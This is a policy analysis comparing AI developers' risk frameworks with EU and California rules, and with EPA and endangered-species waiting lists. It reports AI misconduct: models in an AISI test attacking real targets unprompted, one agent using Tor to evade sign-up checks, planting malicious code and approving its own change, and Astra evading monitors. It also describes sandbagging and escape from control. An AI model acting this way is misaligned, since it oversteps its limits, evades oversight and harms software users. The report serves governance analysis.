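In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming tool, in an espionage campaign. According to Claw Times, an unsigned news site, humans handled only 10–20% of the attack chain, mostly by choosing targets and giving final approval. That percentage is hard to interpret because a few human decisions may matter more than hundreds of routine steps. Even so, the campaign showed that attackers could automate much of a real intrusion with a model already on the market.

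The campaign did not clearly fit Anthropic's definition of cyber operations, which refers to destructive attacks. Spies usually want to steal information unnoticed. But the campaign came close to one of the entry's examples, running extensive intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic removed the entry three months later.

Later evidence suggests that the campaign was part of a wider change. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared the behaviour of attackers behind 832 Claude accounts that Anthropic had banned with a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. They found that attackers were using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations, and that attacks were becoming more autonomous. The analysis covered only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so the findings may not be typical of all misuse.

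All 13,873 malicious actions in the analysis fitted one of the catalogue's categories, but the catalogue also lacked a category for an AI system that directs a whole attack and changes its plan along the way. Anthropic considered this the behaviour that distinguished the most dangerous attackers.

In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic (2026) described cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It argued that AI's effect on the speed and scale of a whole attack posed a greater risk than its ability to produce exploits. This complicates the case for a threshold, because one set for exceptional skill at finding flaws might have covered the most capable model but missed much of the harm that criminals were doing with weaker ones.

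### The results for Claude Mythos Preview

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a network. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10 in May.

A long attack requires high reliability at each step. If every step had the same independent chance of success and a single failure ended the attempt, a model would need to succeed at about 96% of steps to complete the attack 3 times in 10, and about 98% to complete it 6 times in 10. A small gain in reliability can therefore double the number of completed attacks, though these figures are only a rough guide because a real attacker can retry a failed step.

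The improvement from April to May is uncertain because there were few attempts. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time. But the April result alone showed that the model could sometimes carry out a complete attack. A simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one, where staff might notice the intrusion and respond.

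Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview showed models approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which closely matches the first example in the 2024 entry. If Anthropic had turned the entry's definition into a threshold, Mythos Preview would very plausibly have reached it. But by April 2026 the policy no longer included the definition, so Anthropic did not have to decide whether the model met it.

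### An attack on real targets

AISI found more troubling behaviour in July, when it tested Mythos 5 (a later model) and other models without their normal safeguards and with internet access. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), AISI ran one challenge 122 times from 25 to 28 July. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets without being told to, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The post doesn't give the number of runs for each model, so it's unclear which was more likely to attack.

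In the most serious case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project, but it chose the wrong project. It registered accounts through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, to get around the sign-up checks. It then hid the code in a genuine bug fix and used a second account to approve its own change.

Anthropic had no cyber rating to revise, but it raised its assessment of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", mainly because of this test. The change was a precaution, as Anthropic thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low". The misalignment category therefore covers the part of cyber risk that comes from attacks a model starts by itself, but not attacks directed by people, such as a criminal using a model against a hospital. The August report has no chapter or rating for that second danger.

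### Restricted release without a threshold

Anthropic did not offer Mythos Preview to the public. According to ai.rud.is, the company's tests before release had found a meaningful advance in offensive cyber capability. Anthropic published the evidence and launched Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software. It limited Mythos 5 to invited users of that programme and released the same model more widely only as Fable 5, whose classifiers block a broader range of dangerous requests.

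This was close to the tiered access Anthropic had promised in 2024 to consider. It also fits the company's argument about defence, because it gave people who protect important software time to find and fix flaws before attackers had the same tool.

SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that Anthropic divides cyber activity into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. "Dual use" covers work that could help either an attacker or a defender. Fable 5's classifiers allow, monitor or block a request depending on its category, and still permit many defensive and general computing tasks. Anthropic also published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Some jailbreaks unlock only minor misbehaviour, while others unlock a wide range of dangerous help, and Anthropic wanted companies and governments to describe these differences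 consistently.

Anthropic also plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. An attacker can split an operation into requests that each look harmless, and Anthropic says it has caught several attacks only by looking across many requests. The retention period affects customers who had arranged for the company to keep none of their data, so it is a burdensome measure to adopt without a written obligation.

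In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key that gave access to several models, including Mythos Preview. They could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and reported that nobody had taken model weights or customer data. Restricted release gives much less protection if people outside the chosen group can have access unnoticed for that long.

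Anthropic's protection against theft may also be too weak for this risk. Its ASL-3 security is meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not the most capable state attackers, which Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet reliably stop. A government that wanted an automated hacker would have a strong reason to steal Mythos 5, and the classifiers on Fable 5 would not restrict its use of the stolen copy.

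### Judgement or a written threshold

The Mythos decisions are good evidence that a company can handle a risk well by judgement. Anthropic recognised a dangerous advance, limited access, informed the public and built new safeguards before a wider release. A threshold set in 2024 might have worked less well, because it would probably have relied on tests that models soon mastered, and it might have required the same safeguards for everyone when it was sensible to treat defenders differently from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic also clarified that it could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if its policy did not require it.

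But Anthropic has not said how large an advance in hacking ability would lead it to withhold the next model, or how well the classifiers on Fable 5 had to work before launch, so outsiders cannot tell what would have stopped a release. Under the 2025 policy, ASL-3 safeguards had to meet published criteria, including tests by people trying to defeat them and a process for fixing failures quickly. Those criteria applied only to misuse of a capability that had reached its threshold, so they never covered cyber operations.

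The same uncertainty applies to a model that Anthropic calls Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) quoted the company's statement that it had no current plans to release the model externally. This doesn't establish that cyber risk was the reason, or that Anthropic would need any particular safeguard in place before releasing it.

OpenAI, which fully tracks cybersecurity and had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026, gave outsiders more to check. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold, and published the definition it was using. It then paused non-compliant work on Astra, extended its monitoring and planned tests with government agencies. Readers could compare each step with a rule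 OpenAI had written before Astra existed. However, full tracking did not keep Astra off the market or prevent the earlier attack on Hugging Face.

A threshold would also constrain Anthropic less today than it would have in 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, says that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

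Adding cyber to the current table would require Anthropic to assess cyber risk in every Risk Report, state how much danger remained after its safeguards, and say whether a model had crossed the threshold. It would not guarantee that Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, but that rule covers only the risks in the table. Under the current policy, a model that was much better at hacking but no more dangerous in the areas the table covers would not require this analysis.

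## How laws put watched risks back into company frameworks

In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear risk to its watch tier and dropped persuasion from its framework. That July the European Union published a code covering both risks, and in September California passed a law that covers nuclear weapons. OpenAI responded in May 2026 with a second framework, written for legal compliance. It includes both risks, but neither has its own level at which OpenAI must act.

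### Four compulsory risks in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means the most advanced models on the European market. A company can meet these duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments drafted by independent experts for the European Commission. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers severe risks. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

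Companies that sign the Code must always assess four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN): a model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons easier to design or acquire.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation: a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

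CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies must also look for other systemic risks. A company first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It takes account of incidents and near misses involving its own and similar models, and of information from the Commission's AI Office. It then decides which risks are systemic, meaning they are specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. This resembles OpenAI's "unknown unknowns" workstream of 2023, but a company must do it before putting a model on the market. It can reuse earlier work that is still valid.

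For each of the four compulsory risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For any other systemic risk, the company can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. It can release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin.

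A company that signs the Code therefore can't leave one of the four risks in a watch tier just because it is hard to measure, which was part of OpenAI's reason for demoting nuclear risk. The experts' examples of test methods include "proxy evaluations for classified materials", so they seem to have anticipated the problem of secrecy.

The Code also covers the abilities behind OpenAI's other Research Categories, but mostly as possible causes of a loss of control. Its definition of loss of control mentions self-replication and deception. Deception includes sandbagging, in which a model notices a test and underperforms. The Code also lists long-horizon planning and the ability to operate autonomously among the capabilities to consider when identifying risks. A company could therefore write one set of tiers for loss of control without giving replication or sandbagging its own threshold.

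### What California's SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text of the California law. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 calculations. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

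- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition doesn't mention persuasion, so it wouldn't cover a person who used a model to manipulate an election. It also covers less hacking than the EU Code does, because a model that a criminal directs through each step of an attack isn't acting without human oversight.

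The law requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company approaches setting thresholds, applying safeguards and managing the risks of using its models internally. But the law doesn't prescribe any thresholds. A company with nuclear risk in its watch tier could argue that continued research is its approach, which it could not easily do under the EU Code.

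The law has more force once a company has made a specific promise. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue. The law also gives companies a reason to make vague promises. A promise to test every model for sandbagging would be much easier to enforce than a promise to review sandbagging "periodically", which would be very hard to break.

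SB 53 makes it harder for a company to drop a risk from its framework quietly. The company can still remove the risk, but it must publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. It must also review the framework at least once a year.

The table shows how both sets of rules apply to the risks that OpenAI watches or has removed.

| Risk | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | EU Code | SB 53, if the harm is large enough |
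|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | Research Category | Part of CBRN, which must have tiers | Applies if the model gives expert-level help with a weapon |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Outside the framework | Must have tiers | Absent |
| Autonomous replication | Research Category | Part of loss of control, which must have tiers | Applies if the model evades control or commits a listed crime without oversight |
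| Sandbagging and undermining safeguards | Research Categories | Part of loss of control | Applies if the model evades control |
| Long-range autonomy | Research Category | A capability to consider when identifying risks | Absent as a separate risk, but relevant to whether a model acted without oversight |

### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, which it says applies "relevant parts" of its approach to specific legal duties. The document is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it maintains under the EU Code. Its four risk headings match the Code's, but OpenAI treats the risks under them very differently.

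Nuclear and radiological risks fall under CBRN, which has three tiers. A Tier 1 model offers little more than public information does, or gives minor help to experts. Tiers 2 and 3 nearly match the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds for biology.

None of the tiers mentions nuclear or radiological weapons. Tier 3 includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI gives a biological agent as its example. That wording might cover an unusual radiological device, but it fits a known type of nuclear bomb poorly. If a model gave a government's engineers the missing step in an ordinary bomb design, neither of the upper tiers would clearly cover that help. OpenAI repeats its 2025 reasons for treating nuclear risk separately and promises more research and contact with national security experts. These are much the same duties that already applied to the risk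 in the watch tier.

OpenAI's CBRN tiers leave part of the risk unmeasured, because the EU Code's definition of that risk includes nuclear and radiological attacks and the tiers can't register progress towards either. OpenAI could still argue that the tiers satisfy the Code, because the Code treats CBRN as one risk.

OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory". It writes that "this risk tier" may change substantially, although the section contains no tier. It argues that monitoring after release often works better against influence operations than testing before release. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks, but is still developing a way to assess harmful manipulation.

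Under the Code, a company must make such estimates for manipulation and define tiers for it. The full version of OpenAI's framework, which the AI Office can read, may contain tiers that OpenAI hasn't published. If it doesn't, OpenAI appears to fall short of the Code on this point. The Code recognises alternative methods that are more efficient and at least as safe, so OpenAI could try to show that its monitoring qualifies. But Google DeepMind's tests of its Gemini models show that testing for manipulation before release is possible.

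### One scale for loss of control

Loss of control changed the most. It has three tiers, which combine several abilities that OpenAI lists separately in its watch tier:

- At Tier 1, a model can reliably complete complex tasks, but not as well as an expert. It might deceive people in narrow situations when someone prompts it to, for example by underperforming on a test.
- At Tier 2, it matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection by various methods, including monitoring of its chain of thought.
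- At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI's examples include acquiring resources while people try to stop it.

Long-range autonomy, sandbagging, undermining safeguards and replication each have a place on a capability scale. OpenAI has also committed to using the tiers when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. This improves on the Preparedness Framework, which has no level for any of these four risks.

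OpenAI calls the tiers outside self-improvement "exploratory" and warns that they may change substantially. The public document doesn't list the safeguards a model would need at each tier. Combining the abilities also creates a problem that OpenAI avoided in 2025 when it split Model Autonomy into three. As written, Tier 2 seems to require both expert-level work and reliable evasion, so a model that was excellent at hiding its actions but mediocre at long projects might stay at Tier 1.

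In September OpenAI reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors in tests where it was told to try. Whether that was enough for Tier 2 would depend partly on how often a model must succeed to count as doing so "reliably", and OpenAI gives no figure.

### Fifty deaths or thousands

The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer Frontier Governance Framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's dollar threshold is more than a hundred times higher.

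Suppose a model copies itself to rented servers without anyone's direction and steals $3 billion from a payment company in one operation. That loss is far below the harm threshold in the Preparedness Framework, since it would take nearly 70 such thefts to reach even $200 billion. But it exceeds the $1 billion threshold in SB 53 and the Frontier Governance Framework, which both cover theft by a model acting on its own.

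This weakens the argument that autonomous replication belongs in a watch tier because its harm might not be severe enough. A model that funds itself through fraud and extortion could cause $1 billion in damage much more easily than hundreds of billions. OpenAI may therefore have to assess a risk for California that it considers too poorly understood to track under its own policy.

The older framework can also cover harm that the law doesn't. If criminals used a model to commit a million separate frauds costing $300,000 each, the total would be $300 billion. That would meet the Preparedness Framework's severity criterion, though the risk would still have to meet the others. It wouldn't be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because no single incident would cost more than $1 billion and humans would be directing the crimes.

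OpenAI's figures also differ slightly from California's. SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so a chemical release that killed 10 people and seriously injured 500 could meet its threshold. OpenAI mentions only deaths and property damage, but it offers these figures as an example of severe harm, not a complete definition, so it may intend to cover such cases too.

### Which framework applied before May 2026

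SB 53 took effect in January 2026, almost five months before OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said publicly in that period which document was its framework under the law.

SB 53 required OpenAI to have a policy on severe risks on its website, and the Preparedness Framework is the most likely candidate because it was the company's published policy on those risks. When The Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, both the group and Nolan treated the framework as legally binding. In the response that Nolan reported, OpenAI disputed what its framework required but did not deny that the law applied to the framework. OpenAI may simply have preferred to answer the accusation on its facts, so the response isn't an admission. But if the framework was not the policy that SB 53 required, OpenAI would have had to point to another one that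 it had already published.

The answer matters for any case about events before 28 May. The Attorney General would presumably judge GPT-5.3-Codex by the framework that applied when OpenAI released it, so the new document would not excuse an earlier breach. If the Preparedness Framework had been binding, replacing it in May was also arguably a material change that OpenAI had to justify. OpenAI's announcement explains the purpose of the new document but doesn't mention that it replaced an earlier legal framework.

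### Enforcing the Research Category rules

The Research Category rules are in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI no longer designates as its framework under SB 53. If OpenAI stopped reviewing sandbagging, it would break its own policy, but probably not its legal duty to comply with its designated framework. The same applies to the rule on misalignment safeguards for models rated High in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented these safeguards for large-scale internal use. Such a complaint has been harder to turn into a legal case since May, because the Frontier Governance Framework doesn't contain that rule.

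A lawyer might still point to two links between the documents, but neither is a strong basis for enforcing the Research Category rules. OpenAI writes that together the documents "describe OpenAI's practices", which is weaker than promising to follow those practices. It also refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework, but only for more detail on how it governs deployment.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements is more useful. It covers materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, and it isn't limited to the company's legal framework. If OpenAI claimed in a system card that it had corrected its tests for sandbagging when it hadn't, the Attorney General might have a case. OpenAI would have a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It could also avoid the problem by publishing nothing about the category.

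SB 53 also requires some regular review that the Research Category rules lack. By default, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries could include evidence about undermining safeguards or long-range autonomy. But they are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders wouldn't learn whether a watched risk had become more serious.

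The Attorney General's office took no public position on the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint in February. The later attack on Hugging Face fell outside California's rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour. The European Commission's chapter has a broader reporting rule, which requires a company that signs the Code to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody was hurt.

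In August OpenAI called for California to strengthen the law that the company had lobbied against the year before. Fortune (2026) cited an expert who thought stricter rules might help prevent a catastrophe but could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

### Other developers' responses

Anthropic separated its legal commitments from its own policy before OpenAI did. According to the website TensorFeed, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Two months later, Anthropic removed cyber operations from the voluntary policy. It still had to address cyberattacks by a model acting alone, because SB 53 includes them in its definition of catastrophic risk.

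Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to the framework it uses for its own decisions two months after the Commission published the Code, though it didn't cite the Code as a reason. A model that reaches the threshold needs an approved safety case before external release. OpenAI's entry on manipulation, published eight months later in a document written to comply with the law, has no equivalent requirement.

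## Two public waiting lists with deadlines: drinking water and endangered species

OpenAI's Research Categories are less than two years old, and OpenAI has set no date for deciding on any of them. Two US agencies keep much older lists of risks awaiting a decision, under laws that do set deadlines. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists contaminants that may need a drinking water standard, and the Fish and Wildlife Service lists species that may need protection from extinction.

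### How a contaminant gets a standard

Under the U.S. Code's *National drinking water regulations*, EPA must publish a new Contaminant Candidate List every five years. It covers contaminants that have no national standard, that EPA knows or expects to occur in public water systems, and that may need regulation. Every five years, EPA must also decide whether to regulate at least five of them. It decides to regulate if the agency's head, the Administrator, finds that a contaminant passes three tests:

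1. It may harm people's health.
2. It occurs in public water systems often enough, and at high enough levels, to be a public health concern, or is substantially likely to.
3. Regulating it offers a meaningful opportunity to reduce health risks, in the Administrator's "sole judgment".

After deciding to regulate, EPA has 24 months to propose a standard and another 18 to complete it, with one possible extension of 9 months. Opponents can challenge a decision not to regulate in court, but not EPA's choice of which contaminants to list.

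EPA must decide on at least five contaminants every five years, but no individual contaminant has a deadline. EPA chooses which ones to decide on, so it can leave a difficult one on the list indefinitely without refusing to regulate it.

Congress had previously set a stricter rule, ordering EPA in 1986 to regulate 83 contaminants within three years and 25 more every three years after that. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Contaminants Under the Safe Drinking Water Act (SDWA)* (2024), the number of regulated contaminants rose from 23 in 1986 to 84 in 1992. But water utilities, state regulators and EPA itself complained that the schedule was a heavy burden and wasn't based on which contaminants were most dangerous. A 1993 disease outbreak caused by a parasite in Milwaukee's water supply added to concern that the quotas were distracting EPA from urgent threats. In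 1996 Congress replaced the quota of new standards with the present quota of decisions on whether to regulate.

### The count since 1996

The table compares each round with a fixed five-year calendar starting in August 1996, when the current law took effect.

| Decisions completed | Due | Entries on the list used | Refused | Accepted for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2003 | August 2001 | 60 | 9 | 0 |
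| July 2008 | August 2006 | 51 | 11 | 0 |
| February 2011 (perchlorate alone) | Outside the regular rounds | – | 0 | 1 |
| January 2016 | August 2011 | 116 | 4 | 0 |
| March 2021 | August 2016 | 109 | 6 | 2 |
| March 2026 | August 2021 | 81 | 9 | 0 |

EPA has made 42 final decisions, 39 of them not to regulate. It finished every round late, the last three by more than four years each. In the third round it made only four final decisions, one below the minimum unless the separate decision on perchlorate counts. It had proposed to regulate a fifth contaminant, strontium, but postponed the final decision to consider new data and still hasn't made it.

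Two of the three contaminants accepted for regulation, the industrial chemicals PFOA and PFOS, have final standards, which EPA issued in 2024. The same rule covered four related chemicals that EPA had taken up outside the regular rounds. PEER's *Report on the Chemical Regulation Process Under the Safe Drinking Water Act* (2026), from a campaign group of public employees, counts 209 chemicals and chemical groups across all six lists. By that count, EPA has decided on about a fifth of them and set a final standard for about 1%. The total includes chemicals new to the draft sixth list, which EPA has not had time to decide on, but three chemicals have been on every list since the first in 1998.

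A low rate of promotion does not by itself mean the list is failing, because EPA lists contaminants that *may* need regulation, and a careful agency could investigate most of them and find little danger. EPA can also reverse a refusal. It decided in 2008 not to regulate the chemical 2,6-dinitrotoluene, but has put it on the draft sixth list. The agency announced that draft in April 2026, according to its *Drinking Water Contaminant Candidate List (CCL) and Regulatory Determination*, and National Law Review expected EPA to sign the final version by 17 November.

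### Easy decisions and missing data

There is good evidence that EPA met its quota partly by choosing easy cases. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the first 20 decisions, all refusals to regulate. In GAO's report *Safe Drinking Water Act* (2011), an EPA official describes them as the "low hanging fruit". EPA had based 16 of the 20 on evidence that the contaminant rarely or never occurred in drinking water. The law required EPA to give priority to the contaminants of greatest public health concern, but it had chosen those for which it had enough data.

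EPA officials told GAO that a lack of data, not a lack of agency resources, had limited the number of decisions. In 2009 EPA had too little information to decide on at least 100 of the 116 entries on its third list. EPA caused some of this shortage itself. It could have required water systems to test for 60 contaminants in its first two testing programmes, but it chose only 51, and 9 of those in the second programme weren't on the candidate list. Some of the tests also weren't sensitive enough. For 9 of the 20 contaminants that EPA decided not to regulate, the lowest level the tests could report was above the level EPA considered a possible health concern.

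EPA's water office also relied on the agency's research office for health assessments. From 1998 to 2008, the water office lacked adequate health information on 24 listed chemicals, and the research office completed assessments for only two. GAO blamed long-standing productivity problems in the assessment programme. The water office's deadline did little to speed up the research office's work.

EPA later adopted a written procedure for choosing contaminants. Its *Announcement of Final Regulatory Determinations for Contaminants* (2026) explains how this worked in the fifth round. Of the 81 entries, 35 had enough data for a closer look, and 14 of those had enough for EPA to apply the three tests. EPA decided not to regulate nine of the 14 and, according to its *Response to Public Comments on RD 5* (2026), deferred a decision on the other five.

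The nine refusals had better evidence behind them than many of the early ones, because the tests for all nine contaminants could detect them at or below the level of possible health concern. But most were again easy cases. No water system in the main survey exceeded that level for four of the contaminants, and only 0.2% of systems did even for the most common, a group of algal toxins called microcystins.

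### Perchlorate, listed since 1998

Perchlorate, a chemical used in rocket fuel and fireworks, can interfere with the thyroid gland. Changes in a pregnant woman's thyroid hormones can affect her child's brain development. EPA put perchlorate on its first list in 1998, and in 2008 announced a preliminary decision not to regulate it.

GAO found that EPA had not followed its usual process for this decision. Staff normally recommend whether to regulate a contaminant, but this time the head of the water office told them to prepare a decision not to regulate perchlorate. The instruction reflected an agreement between senior officials at EPA and other federal agencies, and EPA left that agreement out of the public record of the decision. EPA asked for more comments in 2009 and decided in February 2011 that perchlorate did need a standard.

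By law, EPA then had until May 2015 at the latest to complete the standard. In 2013 its scientific advisers recommended a new model to estimate harm to children exposed before birth, and EPA spent several years building it and having outside experts review it. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued in 2016 over the missed deadlines and obtained a binding schedule. In 2019 EPA proposed a limit of 56 micrograms per litre but also asked whether to drop the plan. In 2020 it withdrew its decision to regulate, on the grounds that a national standard would do little to reduce health risks.

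In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that EPA could not withdraw a final decision to regulate a contaminant, even if new science had undermined it. So in January 2026 EPA again proposed a standard for perchlorate, with possible limits of 20, 40 or 80 micrograms per litre. EPA says in the proposal, *National Primary Drinking Water Regulation for Perchlorate* (2026), that the benefits don't justify the costs and that perchlorate no longer passes the tests for regulation. In March the SBA Office of Advocacy asked EPA to abandon the plan, which would affect small water systems (*Advocacy Calls on EPA to Withdraw Proposed Perchlorate Standards*, 2026).

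EPA's *Perchlorate in Drinking Water* states that the agency must sign the final rule by 21 May 2027. That would be 29 years after EPA first listed perchlorate and 12 years after the final legal deadline. The delay was not entirely due to neglect, since the science was uncertain and EPA improved it. EPA reports that perchlorate levels in drinking water have fallen since 2011, partly because some water systems acted without a national standard.

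### Species that are "warranted but precluded"

The Endangered Species Act has a stronger rule, because its deadlines apply to each species. Anyone can petition the Fish and Wildlife Service to protect a species. If the petition contains substantial evidence, the Service must decide within 12 months of receiving it whether protection is warranted. It then normally has a year from a formal proposal to make a final decision, so the process should take about two years.

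The Act also allows the Service to find that protection is "warranted but precluded", meaning that the species qualifies but work on other species has to come first. The species then becomes a candidate but does not receive the Act's legal protections. To make this finding, the Service must publish its reasons and show that it is making "expeditious progress" on other listings. It must reconsider the species every year, and opponents can challenge each finding in court.

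Even so, the Service could renew the finding year after year. Puckett, Kesler and Greenwald (2016) studied 1,338 species that received protection between 1974 and 2014 and found a median wait of about 12 years, six times as long as the law intends. The median therefore leaves out species that were still waiting.

Greenwald and colleagues (2019) identified 71 protected species that were extinct or possibly extinct and were last seen before they gained protection. Some may have vanished before anyone asked for their protection, so 71 is not the number that died out on the candidate list. Greenwald works for the Center for Biological Diversity, which regularly sues the Service over delays. Still, the finding shows why a late decision can be worse than an imperfect one when the harm is irreversible.

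Limited capacity helped cause the backlog. Congress caps what the Service may spend on listing species, and the "precluded" finding exists because the Service can't process every species at once. A lawsuit that forces it to decide on one species can therefore delay its work on another.

In 2011 the Service settled lawsuits with the Center for Biological Diversity and another environmental group, WildEarth Guardians. It agreed that by September 2016 it would either propose protection for each of the 251 species on its 2010 candidate list or find that protection was not warranted. It could no longer postpone these cases by calling them precluded. In 2015, for example, it decided that the greater sage-grouse, a candidate since 2010, no longer needed to be listed, citing new federal and state conservation plans.

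### Deadlines, reasons and lawsuits

Both records suggest that deadlines are more effective when they apply to individual entries and can't be extended. EPA could meet its quota with contaminants found in few people's drinking water, while others stayed on the list for decades. The Service had a deadline for each species but could extend it every year until the 2011 settlements removed that option. But if EPA had been forced to decide on every contaminant in 2009, it would have had to guess about most of them for lack of evidence.

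The duty to give reasons made bad decisions easier to detect, but there is less evidence that it prevented them. GAO was able to identify EPA's weak tests by comparing the agency's published decisions with its data, though EPA had not disclosed the problem clearly. In the first two rounds, public comments changed none of the decisions EPA was finalising. EPA has to explain fully only the decisions it makes on contaminants, whereas the Service must give reasons for leaving a species on the waiting list.

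The right to sue had the clearest effect on timing. Lawsuits produced the binding schedule for perchlorate and the 2016 deadline for candidate species. But the 2023 ruling on perchlorate may make EPA more reluctant to promote contaminants, because it can no longer reverse a decision to regulate. EPA is now considering extra studies of benefits and treatment methods before it decides to regulate. These studies could prevent poorly justified standards, but they would add to the work EPA must finish before promoting a contaminant.
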